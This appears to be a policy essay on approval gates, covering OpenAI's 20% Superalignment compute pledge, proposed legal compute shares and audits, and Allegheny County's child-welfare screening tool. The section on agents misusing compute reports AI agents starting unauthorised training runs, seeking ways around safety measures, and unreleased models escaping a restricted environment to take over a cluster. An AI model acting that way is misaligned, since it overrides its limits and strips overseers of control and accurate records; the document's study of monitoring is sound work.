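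Customer service, safety work and research compete for the same chips. Serving customers brings in revenue now and a better model brings in revenue later, while much safety research is useful because it prevents harm that might never have happened anyway. That makes safety research easy to cut when a product launch needs more compute. A company that wants to protect safety research has to limit its own executives' power to reassign that compute.

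### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. At the top of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI says it is dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeats the promise and adds that the compute will go "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

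OpenAI's 20% pledge applied only to compute "secured to date", so it did not cover anything the company acquired after July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the pledge would come to 20 units, or an average of 5 a year over four years. Those 5 units would be a fifth of the company's compute in a year when it used 25 units in total, but only 2.5% in a year when it used 200. It is unclear whether "secured" includes chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

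It is also unclear who was to get the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected "many teams to contribute". It was more definite about the kind of work, describing the team's research as an addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and other risks. On that wording, testing ChatGPT for bias would not count toward the 20%.

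### What the team received

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the Superalignment team never got close to the promised amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. The team drew its compute from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn.

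One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of it in the fourth.

All of these sources were anonymous, and people who wanted more compute may have exaggerated how little they had. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, though another said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI disbanded the team after its two leaders left. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker has since reported that the team received only about 1–2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

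In July 2024, five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment and, if so, what steps it was taking. They asked what percentage it was actually using for safety research only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving the number by answering yes. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research "over multiple years". Altman wrote in a post, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

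That purpose is broader than superintelligence alignment, and it would let OpenAI count safety work on its existing products. The four years also do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the pledge if most of the compute was always meant for the final year. Critics cannot prove a breach before then, although the team that was supposed to do much of the work no longer exists.

### The parts of a gate that OpenAI lacked

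OpenAI's approval gate worked against its 20% pledge. The safety team needed permission to exceed a small quarterly compute budget, which executives could set far below 20% without anyone's approval.

| Part of a gate | What OpenAI had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline plan | A total of 20% over four years | An amount for each quarter, a unit, and a rule for which work counts |
| Tolerance | Nothing | A limit on how far one quarter could fall short |
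| Monitoring | Internal budgets | Regular figures for someone outside management |
| Request | Flex requests from researchers who wanted more | A request from executives who wanted to give less |
| Reviewer | Executives with other projects to supply | Someone with no stake in those projects |
| Enforcement | Power to refuse extra compute | Power to block a budget that broke the pledge |

The unit used to measure compute matters because an old chip does less work in an hour than a new one. If the New Yorker's report is right, even the 1–2% figure may overstate how much work the team could do.

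Staff could have provided some of the missing monitoring by speaking out, but OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged this by letting the company take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never done so and would change the paperwork, but Kahn's sources still feared losing their jobs or shares. A gate is supposed to protect an allocation even when no powerful person is there to defend it, but the sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute.

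### Minimum shares set by government

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed replacing promises of this kind with legal minimums. The proposal is part of *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas for slowing AI development in the United States. The group, which publishes forecasts and policy scenarios about advanced AI, is confident that a strong slowdown would be good by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts put that between 2027 and 2030.

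The US government would require each leading AI company to spend at least 70% of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on published safety research. At most 5% would remain for capabilities research. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to nonprofits that work on AI safety. The government would measure how fast AI capabilities were improving and adjust the minimums accordingly.

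Independent auditors would check the shares from inside the company, with about as much access as a privileged employee, because customer use is easy to fake. An outside firm could buy access to a company's model, use it to generate training data and send the data back. The compute would count as customer inference while helping to build the next model. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify the shares if the penalties were harsh, but it prefers auditors.

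This plan has the definite figures and outside monitoring that OpenAI's pledge lacked. It would still depend on a workable definition of safety research.

### Telling safety research from capabilities research

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty separating safety research from capabilities research. Companies know much more than regulators do about their own experiments, and most research will probably advance both. For example, OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to have AI systems help evaluate work that people find hard to judge. This could help people supervise a powerful model, but a company could use the same evaluations to train a more capable one. Either label would be defensible for such a project, so a dishonest researcher could choose whichever one came with more compute.

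The group proposes a simpler check, in which auditors confirm that the company has published the work. By default, a company would have to publish the results and code for everything it ran on the safety share. If it used that share for capabilities research, it would pay for all the compute and its competitors would get the benefits for free. Outsiders could also spot flagrant violations by reading the publications.

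How well this deters cheating depends on how useful the published work is to competitors. Some findings are useful only with the company's own models or data, so publishing them would give little away. A company far ahead of its rivals might not mind giving away more.

The AI Futures Project also concedes that the publication requirement could weaken the safety research itself. Companies would not want to use their most advanced code and algorithms in experiments they had to publish, so their researchers might study systems unlike the ones that matter most. The proposal would therefore let companies withhold certain kinds of code with advance approval, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could also appeal to the auditors to withhold more in a particular case. The auditors would have full records of the work and instructions to make sure any capabilities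 progress was published.

The appeal is an approval gate on departures from the publication rule. To decide an appeal, an auditor has to recognise capabilities progress, a judgement that publication was meant to make unnecessary. The auditor at least makes this judgement less often and with the records at hand, though that advantage would shrink if companies appealed over most of their code.

Because of these uncertainties, the group would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the minimum to something like 25% once the rules seemed to work.

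It also describes an alternative that it presents as competitive with publication. The research would stay private, and auditors would verify that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capabilities insights in its leading models. The minimum would depend on the estimated gain. Researchers could work on the company's real systems, but the auditors would have to make the difficult judgement about every project. Estimating the gain does suit research that mixes safety and capabilities better than labelling it as one or the other.

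### What a request to depart from the shares would contain

All of these exceptions concern publication. The proposal has no procedure for a company that wants to go temporarily below 25% for safety or 70% for customers, although there could be good reasons to do so. For example, a company with 100,000 GPUs might launch a product that attracts far more customers than it expected, and want to cut the safety share from 25% to 15% for 21 days.

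The request would have to state the amount of compute in GPU-hours as well as percentages, in this case about 5 million GPU-hours (10,000 GPUs for 504 hours). It should also specify the type of chip and where the compute will go. The capabilities share stays at 5% if all ten percentage points go to customers, but triples to 15% if they go to training a new model. An auditor should be able to confirm afterwards that the compute went where the company said it would.

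A reviewer also needs to know which safety experiments the departure would stop or delay. The person who leads those experiments should write that part of the request, since an executive who wants the compute for something else is a poor judge of how much a delay would harm the safety work. The request should also list earlier departures, so that the reviewer will notice if the company claims a temporary shortage every quarter.

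Finally, the company should say how it will return the compute. If it took ten percentage points from safety for 21 days, it could return them over the next 63 days by raising the safety share to about 28.3%. If customers kept their 70% minimum meanwhile, capabilities research would fall to about 1.7%. A company that expected this cut to its research would probably make few frivolous requests.

The auditors would have the access to check all this, but the government might prefer to decide itself because it sets the minimums. Either one would have to decide within days.

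### How a 5% limit can stretch

A strict limit on capabilities research can be much looser than it looks if some of the safety work advances capabilities as well:

effective capabilities share = capabilities share + (safety share × fraction that advances capabilities)

If a fifth of the 25% safety share in fact advances capabilities, the capabilities share doubles from 5% to 10%. The AI Futures Project assumes a spillover of this size in its own modelling, but the true fraction is unknown. A tenth would give 7.5%, and two-fifths would give 15%. Spillover has such a large effect here because the permitted capabilities share is small. At a company that already spent 40% of its compute on capabilities, the same 5 points would raise the share only to 45%.

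Publication should reduce the fraction, because companies would have less reason to use the safety share for capabilities work. But any progress that spilled over would be available to everyone. If three companies of equal size each published 5 points' worth of capabilities progress, each could use up to 15 points' worth on top of its own 5%. The real figure would be lower, since some findings would overlap.

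Averaging the shares over a long period can also loosen the limit, and the AI Futures Project doesn't specify what period auditors should use. Over 90 days, 5% of a company's compute equals 4.5 days at full capacity. The company could do no capabilities research for 85.5 days, use every chip it has on a single training run for the last 4.5, and truthfully report 5%.

A company that used all its chips for 4.5 days would have to stop serving customers during the run, so using half of them for nine days is more realistic. But if the periods were fixed quarters, the company could use all its chips for the last 4.5 days of one quarter and the first 4.5 days of the next, which would give it nine days in a row at full capacity. Auditors could prevent this by checking the previous 90 days every day.

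The total compute is the same whether the company spreads it out or uses it all at once. But in a burst, the company could finish a much more capable model between two reports, and a reviewer would learn of it too late to object. A daily limit of 10% would spread the same compute over at least 45 days, while a limit of exactly 5% would leave no tolerance.

### Moving compute only after a threshold

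In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. In response, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to customers and new applications, or to research that makes AI safer or society more resilient. The institute would not set minimum shares in advance.

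The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, would prepare guidelines on how to divide resources between capabilities research and safety techniques, and how to move researchers and compute without ruining the companies commercially. The institute does not claim that the automation of AI research already justifies such a reallocation, and it does not ask anyone to commit to following the guidelines.

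This approach places little burden on companies if the dangers never appear, whereas a 5% cap on capabilities research would place a heavy one on them. Its disadvantage is that it relies heavily on decisions officials would have to make in a hurry. Crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of a reallocation, so a company could keep its existing allocation while officials deliberated. The AI Futures Project's minimums would already be in force.

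The institute wants companies to publish breakdowns of their compute use but advises against requiring this by law. Without those figures, the government would struggle to tell whether a company had reallocated any compute. The institute also proposes placing government staff inside the companies, who could check for themselves if they were allowed to see the compute records. A new allocation would still need a rule on who could approve departures from it.

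### Agents that misuse compute

AI agents, as well as executives, can depart from a company's compute allocation. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) call on leading AI companies to build tools that detect their own AI agents "egregiously misusing compute". An agent might start an unauthorised training run or use large amounts of inference to look for ways around the company's safety measures. The tools could include monitoring and limits on the compute for each experiment. They would have to withstand agents that try to defeat them, unless there was strong evidence that the agents were trustworthy. These recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

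Clymer and colleagues want these tools in place by the time agents do most of a company's research and engineering. They define this as the point when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers.

Misuse of compute by AI agents could make a company's reported shares wrong without any executive knowing. If an agent ran its own training job under a safety account, the safety share would look larger than it was. This worry is realistic, since the Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters. Even honest managers can't give an auditor an accurate account if they don't know what the company's agents are running.

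The two proposals would catch different problems, though. Tools that detect egregious misuse by agents would not reveal that executives had moved a few percentage points of compute from safety to a product launch, and quarterly audits of the shares would be too slow to stop an agent. Clymer and colleagues point out that scientists have called for a ban on AI systems improving themselves without explicit human approval, but that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. They come closest to an answer when they say that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested.

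### What compute accounting can verify

Compute accounting checks whether the computing a company declares adds up to all the computing its data centres did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work between countries that don't trust each other. The company or country declares what it ran, and inspectors re-run a sample of that work to see whether they get the claimed results. They also use sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing the data centre did in total. If the declared jobs add up to less than that, the data centre also ran work that wasn't declared. Finding an undeclared data centre takes other methods, such as intelligence work or whistleblowers.

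Much of this technology does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the sensors and the security features built into chips until researchers make substantial progress on open technical problems. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation, but their success depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, but it thinks enforcement within one country may be feasible now because the government can threaten companies with legal action.

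The AI Futures Project's shares would also require precise accounting. In a 30-day month, 100,000 GPUs provide 72 million GPU-hours, so a 5% capabilities share is 3.6 million GPU-hours. If the power readings were accurate only to within 5%, a company could hide a second capabilities programme as large as the permitted one. The same error would matter much less for the 70% customer share.

Even perfect accounting would not show what the work was for. A training run that tests a safeguard and one that improves a product can use the same amount of power and have equally accurate records, so power readings cannot distinguish them. The code and data give a reviewer more evidence, but they raise the problem of mixed research again. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that verifying a technical rule does not establish whether the rule achieves its policy aim. They also define large-scale use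 as thousands of chips running for several months, so a 4.5-day burst would be too short to count.

It is easier to start with a company's own records. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list the distribution of compute among the measures that companies could track fairly easily, although someone still has to develop systems to classify the uses. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they would be no use for a gate because they can hide changes at individual companies. If one company cut its safety share from 25% to 15% and another of the same size raised its share from 15% to 25%, the total would stay the same.

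### Evidence that decision-makers explain away

Accurate figures achieve nothing if the people who receive them find reasons not to act. They can blame a shortfall on an accounting error, call it temporary, or decide that a particular launch justified it. OpenAI's history supports this objection. The executives who refused the Superalignment team's requests knew about the shortage at the time. After Leike made it public and senators asked about it, OpenAI restated its promise in broader terms. More monitoring alone would probably not have changed this, because nothing obliged the company to act on the results.

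But the vagueness of the pledge made the shortage much easier to excuse. A company with a legal minimum of 25% and an audited figure of 17% could not plausibly claim to be on track. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument when it compares compute shares with a limit on the total risk a company may create, as judged by independent assessors. The group thinks a risk limit would be ideal if governments implemented it well, but it expects companies to press the assessors to find their models safe, and says nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A company could also bribe officials to ignore a breach of its compute shares, but the group thinks this would be easier to catch because a breach is more clear-cut.

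The objection is therefore weaker against fixed shares than against assessments of risk. It still applies wherever the shares depend on judgement, such as when auditors decide how much code a company may withhold. The AI Futures Project would also adjust its publication rules until they seemed to produce safety progress "but not too much capabilities progress". Officials who wanted to avoid a dispute with a powerful company could easily persuade themselves that the rules already did this.

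Setting the consequences in advance would help. For example, any unapproved shortfall beyond the tolerance could automatically raise the next quarter's safety minimum by twice the missing amount. An official who wanted to excuse the company would then have to step in openly and give reasons, instead of just doing nothing. The rule would sometimes punish an honest mistake, so it would need a quick appeals process.

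### Laws and companies so far

No AI company seems to require human approval before departing from its planned compute shares. The two state laws that the Institute for Progress discusses, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not require it either. Both laws make leading AI companies publish frameworks for managing serious risks, including risks from models that they use only internally. Neither requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, and companies have almost no legal duty to publish how they divide their compute.

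Bills before Congress would add to these duties. According to the institute, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would extend incident reporting to internal models that can greatly speed up AI research. None of these provisions sets a minimum share of compute for safety or requires anyone's approval to cut that share. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report legal violations or dangers to the public. An employee who reported a cut in safety compute would have a stronger claim to protection if the law set a minimum share, because the cut itself could then be a violation.

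According to the AI Futures Project, many companies have voluntarily gone further and begun to share information about their risks with METR, which evaluates AI models. The AI Futures Project wants the government and the companies to pilot a safety minimum of 5–20% now, partly because the details of the publication rule are still unsettled.

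## Supervisor approval for overriding a child-welfare risk score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county investigates the reports with the highest scores by default, and since August 2016 a supervisor has had to approve any decision to dismiss one.

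The scarce resource is investigators' time. An investigator visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, may collect medical records, and must finish within 60 days. Allegheny County received 15,768 reports in 2017, according to its Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff investigated about 45% of the reports they had discretion over, both before and after the tool arrived. They think the rate held steady because the agency investigates as many cases as its resources allow. An unnecessary investigation therefore puts one family through an intrusive visit and takes time from another family's case.

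### From a phone call to a score

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that state staff first sort each report into one of two legal categories. If a report alleges abuse as defined by state law, the county must investigate and the score plays no part. The county may investigate or dismiss reports in the other category, which mostly concerns neglect and made up about 85% of the reports studied.

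A screener at the county's call centre gathers details from the person making the report, reads the county's records on everyone involved and then runs the tool. This typically takes 30 to 60 minutes. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 but shows the screener only the highest score. The screener recommends investigating or dismissing the report, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

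The score predicts events that follow a report and does not measure abuse directly. For each child, Version 1 predicted the chance of a foster placement within two years if the county investigated, and the chance of another report within two years if it didn't. Each prediction came from a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a family and converts the total into a probability. County records supplied the facts, such as earlier maltreatment reports, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care.

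Version 2, introduced in late 2018, no longer predicted whether a family would be reported again, because people may make repeat reports for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect. Its weights come from LASSO, a kind of regression that discards facts that add little to the prediction. Version 3 was in use by July 2019. All three versions are scoring formulas, although some researchers call the tool machine learning because software derives the weights from past cases.

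The county tested version 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, which compares an investigated child who later entered foster care with one who did not. The county found that the child who entered foster care had the higher score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Staff could therefore often be right when they disagree with the score.

### The default and the supervisor

Version 1 flagged a report as a "mandatory screen-in" when any child's foster-placement score was 18 or more. A supervisor could still dismiss the report, which is why the county puts the term in quotation marks. The rules have since changed, and the last row of the table lists the rules that Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described in April 2024.

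| Rules | Investigate by default | Dismiss by default |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (August 2016 to November 2018) | Placement score of 18–20 for any child | None |
| Later rules, as Rittenhouse and colleagues describe them | Score of 18–20 and a child aged 16 or under | Score of 10 or less and no child under 12 |
| April 2024 | Score of 18–20 and a child under 16 | Score of 12 or less and every child aged 7 or over |

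When one of the later defaults applies, the screener sees a "high-risk" or "low-risk" label instead of a number. Reports with middle scores have no default, so the screener can decide either way without needing a supervisor to approve an override.

The supervisor must explicitly approve a decision to dismiss a high-risk report, but not a decision to investigate a low-risk one. This makes sense if leaving a child in danger is much worse than investigating a family unnecessarily. The rule also makes it easier to add to investigators' workload than to reduce it.

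A supervisor already decides every discretionary report, so the approval adds less than it appears to. The flag adds a default and a record, because the county documents and reviews overrides. The supervisor relies on what the screener has gathered, including the details of the call, so a poor account of the call could mislead both of them. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' official page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as in use.

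### How often supervisors override the default

Under version 1, the county investigated 61% of flagged reports, so supervisors overrode the default for the other 39%. It also investigated 47% of high-scoring reports without a flag, 42% of medium-scoring reports and 31% of low-scoring ones. Other estimates of the override rate are lower. It was 37% in the tool's first full year, according to the county, and 34% up to December 2017, based on De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures. An early study by Chouldechova and colleagues (2018), which the county cites, put it at about a quarter. The estimates cover different periods, and the studies probably excluded different reports.

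The county's 2024 paper says only that supervisors override the defaults "regularly" in the later versions, so it is hard to know whether the revised model and rules have made overrides less common. Even the lowest figure for version 1 is far above the rates at which officials in Poland and Spain changed a computed classification.

An override rate doesn't show how many departures the gate prevented. Suppose screeners recommend dismissing 39 of 100 flagged reports and the supervisor agrees every time. The override rate is 39%, and the approval requirement has prevented nothing. The rate is also 39% if screeners recommend dismissing 50 and the supervisor refuses 11. To tell these cases apart, the county would have to publish the screeners' recommendations alongside the final decisions. Even then, the figures wouldn't show how often screeners recommended an investigation because they expected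 the supervisor to refuse a dismissal.

The tool as a whole did change decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues identified the earlier reports that it would have flagged. Staff had investigated 58% of them, compared with 71% of equivalent reports after the tool came into use. The increase could come from the score, the default or the need for approval, since all three began together.

### When the tool displayed the wrong score

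During version 1, a technical fault made some database queries return zero when the true value was different, so the tool's calculation could omit part of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

The analysis covered 11,802 reports from the 19 months before the tool's launch and the 17 months after it. It excluded reports without a score, reports the county was legally required to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly correct, but some were wrong enough to add or remove a flag.

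Staff overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of mistaken ones. They still investigated the other 57% of reports flagged by mistake.

Staff handled scores that were too low much better than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators, who never see the score, then accepted more than half of the underscored families in this group for services, but only 15% of the others. When the correct score called for a flag, staff were about as likely to investigate regardless of the displayed score, even if it was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, staff showed a similarly clear pattern only among the highest scores.

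The approval requirement may have contributed to this difference, because it made mistaken flags harder to override and didn't affect decisions to investigate a low-scoring family. But it is also easier for a screener to notice an alarming record that the tool missed than to work out why a score is too high. The study can't separate these explanations.

The results are evidence against strong automation bias in this office, and they are better than Green's review of human oversight would suggest. They don't show that staff recognised the errors. Staff could still read the correct records, so they could have produced the same pattern by ignoring the score and judging each family from its file. Screeners had also learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

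Staff who followed a mistaken flag may still have made a reasonable decision. A flag was mistaken if the correct score was below 18, but a family with a score of 16 may well need a visit. Staff investigated 47% of high-scoring reports that had no flag, so they might have investigated many of the wrongly flagged families anyway. The fault's errors were also unusually easy to detect, because the right information was still on file. When a model produces a wrong score from correct information, staff have no discrepancy to find.

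The study covers only final decisions, so it doesn't show whether screeners or supervisors caught the mistaken flags. It therefore doesn't test whether requiring a supervisor's approval helps.

### Staff decisions compared with the algorithm alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) simulates what would have happened if the tool had made every discretionary decision alone. The county says it never uses the tool this way, but some critics fear it might someday do so to save money. In the simulation, a score of 15 or more led to an investigation.

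In April 2022, the county sent the team a corrected dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the second analysis. The last row below comes from its counts and covers a stricter rule, under which the county would investigate only flagged children.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
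|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Algorithm alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Algorithm alone, flagged children only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Staff using the tool had a much smaller racial gap than the algorithm would have had alone. But the simulated policy would also have investigated 58% of all children, many more than the staff did and probably more than investigators could handle. A fairer comparison would have the algorithm choose the same number of children as the staff. Its threshold would then fall between the two thresholds in the table, so its gap would probably still exceed 7.1 points.

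The corrected data reversed the result on accuracy. In the first analysis, the algorithm alone was right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for staff using the tool. With the corrected data, the algorithm was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a clear conclusion about which is more accurate. In both analyses, the difference in accuracy between Black and white children was smaller for staff than for the algorithm. In the second, it was 5.8 percentage points for staff and 13.6 for the algorithm.

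The researchers also interviewed staff and watched them work. Staff considered each report as a whole and made allowances for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for evidence that the parents abused drugs. The worker said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Discounting old records could narrow the gap if Black parents are more likely to have them, whether or not the worker has race in mind.

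Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared staff with the tool to staff without it. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. They estimate that the tool reduced this gap by about 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Two of the three authors helped build the tool, so they had an interest in a favourable result.

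The two findings are compatible. Staff appear to have offset some of the disparities in the scores, and the tool appears to have reduced the disparities in the decisions staff made before it was introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the algorithm-only policy is purely theoretical. They found most of the improvement among high-scoring reports, where investigation is usually the default. The default may therefore have reduced inconsistent dismissals, and the county would lose that benefit if supervisors approved every request to depart from it.

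### What staff know and what they doubt

The screener has just heard the allegation, whereas the score comes from administrative records. According to the county's 2024 summary, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that screeners used the details of an allegation to build a causal account of the case, then relied on that account to decide whether to follow the score. A screener can't tell from a record of three earlier reports whether a parent has since recovered from an addiction or a violent partner has moved back in, but the caller might know.

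In a survey six months after launch, only half of the screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk. The doubts seemed to arise because it couldn't consider individual circumstances, such as services already helping a family. Nearly three-quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. Some of these screeners were probably right, because the fault that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied occurred during the tool's first year. The survey was small, though. Its percentages are consistent with about 18 respondents, and the county had only 23 screener positions in 2019.

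In the survey, 89% of staff said they understood the tool's data sources, but Kawakami and colleagues later found that screeners didn't know which facts the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly different information to see how the score changed. Some also felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it. These screeners may let a bad recommendation stand, which would look like agreement in the override rate.

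*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) provides more direct evidence from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When a score contradicted their decision, they argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to history and certain risk factors and lacked knowledge of the context. They rarely changed the decision to match the score, though the transcripts showed no principled resistance to algorithms. Their objections could be correct in many cases, but caseworkers could raise them against any score built from records, because all such scores depend on history and leave out some context. A supervisor who accepts these objections without asking for specifics will therefore approve bad overrides as well as good ones.

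Screeners have had little chance to learn which of their objections were right. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that, before the tool, screeners did not learn what happened to families after they made a recommendation. The county now plans to tell them which kinds of override improve or worsen performance, but to do this well it needs to know how overrides turned out.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

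If the county dismisses a report, it also can't learn what an investigation would have found, and if it investigates, it can't learn whether the family would have been fine without a visit. Evaluators call this selective outcomes, or selective labels, because the decision they are evaluating determines which outcomes they can see.

Suppose the tool flags 100 reports, one per family. As under version 1, the county investigates 61 and supervisors approve dismissing 39. Suppose investigators find that 24 of the 61 families need services, which is close to the average rate for that version. Nobody visits the other 39 families, and any number of them might have needed help, so the total in need could be anywhere from 24 to 63. Nobody can tell from the investigators' files whether the supervisors' overrides were right.

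Later reports about the dismissed families are weak evidence of whether the dismissals were right. A neighbour with a grudge may report a safe family again, and a child whom few adults see may suffer without anyone reporting it. For this reason, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, had to use two different standards. A decision to investigate counted as accurate if the county took further action, and a dismissal counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Under the second standard, an override that left a child in unreported danger would count as accurate.

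The same problem affects the correct scores that De-Arteaga and colleagues used as a benchmark. The placement model could be trained only on children whom the county had investigated, because the others could not be placed through that route. Its predictions therefore rest on less evidence for the kinds of family that staff used to dismiss. An investigation can also lead to support that keeps a child safely at home, which makes an accurate high score look like a false alarm.

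Stapleton and colleagues also object to accuracy figures because staff have different aims from those the tool was designed for. They compare judging staff by the tool's targets to scoring someone at a game they are "not actually playing". A screener may dismiss a report because the child is safe today, even if a placement within two years is likely. Whether that is an error depends on what the county wants investigations to achieve, which can't be determined from a prediction.

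One way to avoid this problem is to use outcomes that are recorded for everyone, such as hospital visits. The county found that children with a placement score of 20 had hospital visits for self-inflicted injury or suicide at 21 times the rate of those with a score of 1 (0.65% compared with 0.03%). This supports the score as a measure of risk, but it compares only the two ends of the scale and doesn't test the overrides.

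Random assignment gives stronger evidence. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe an experiment by Grimon and Mills (2022) that gave child-protection workers access to a risk score at random. Access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. The county could test its gate in a similar way by investigating a small random sample of the families whose reports supervisors had agreed to dismiss. But those families would go through an intrusive investigation that both the screener and supervisor thought unnecessary. Starting with overrides that the supervisor found difficult would reduce this burden on families, though the results would apply only to difficult cases.

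### The county's defence and its critics

The county argues that the fair comparison is with the decisions staff made before the tool, when they had many of the same records but little time or guidance for using them. Researchers later found that staff had investigated 48% of the lowest-scoring cases, of which only 1% led to a foster placement within two years, and had dismissed one in four of the highest-scoring cases. Half of the highest-scoring children the county did investigate entered foster care. These figures are a good argument for giving staff some statistical help, although they are partly based on the tool's own scores as a measure of which cases deserved attention.

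The county-commissioned evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince gives qualified support. After the tool's introduction, the county investigated about the same share of reports, but more of the children it investigated needed further help. Families whose reports it dismissed were no less likely to face another report. Individual screeners did not become measurably more consistent, but that comparison included 11 screeners, so it could have detected only a very large change.

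The county also points out that it limits the score's use by not showing it to investigators or courts, so a high score can't directly influence their decisions about a family. The county describes staff disagreement with the score as evidence of prudent use. That interpretation is reasonable, but the disagreement could also mean that staff are ignoring good advice. Only better evidence about outcomes could show which is true.

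Critics object to the records used to calculate the score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that the child-welfare system watches some families too closely and makes arbitrary decisions about them, and that tools like Allegheny's absorb these biases. A family that relies on public mental health care appears in the county's data, while one that pays a private therapist may not. The county doesn't use race in the model, but it acknowledges that other factors, such as criminal history, may reflect institutional bias. In version 2, it stopped using public benefits as a factor.

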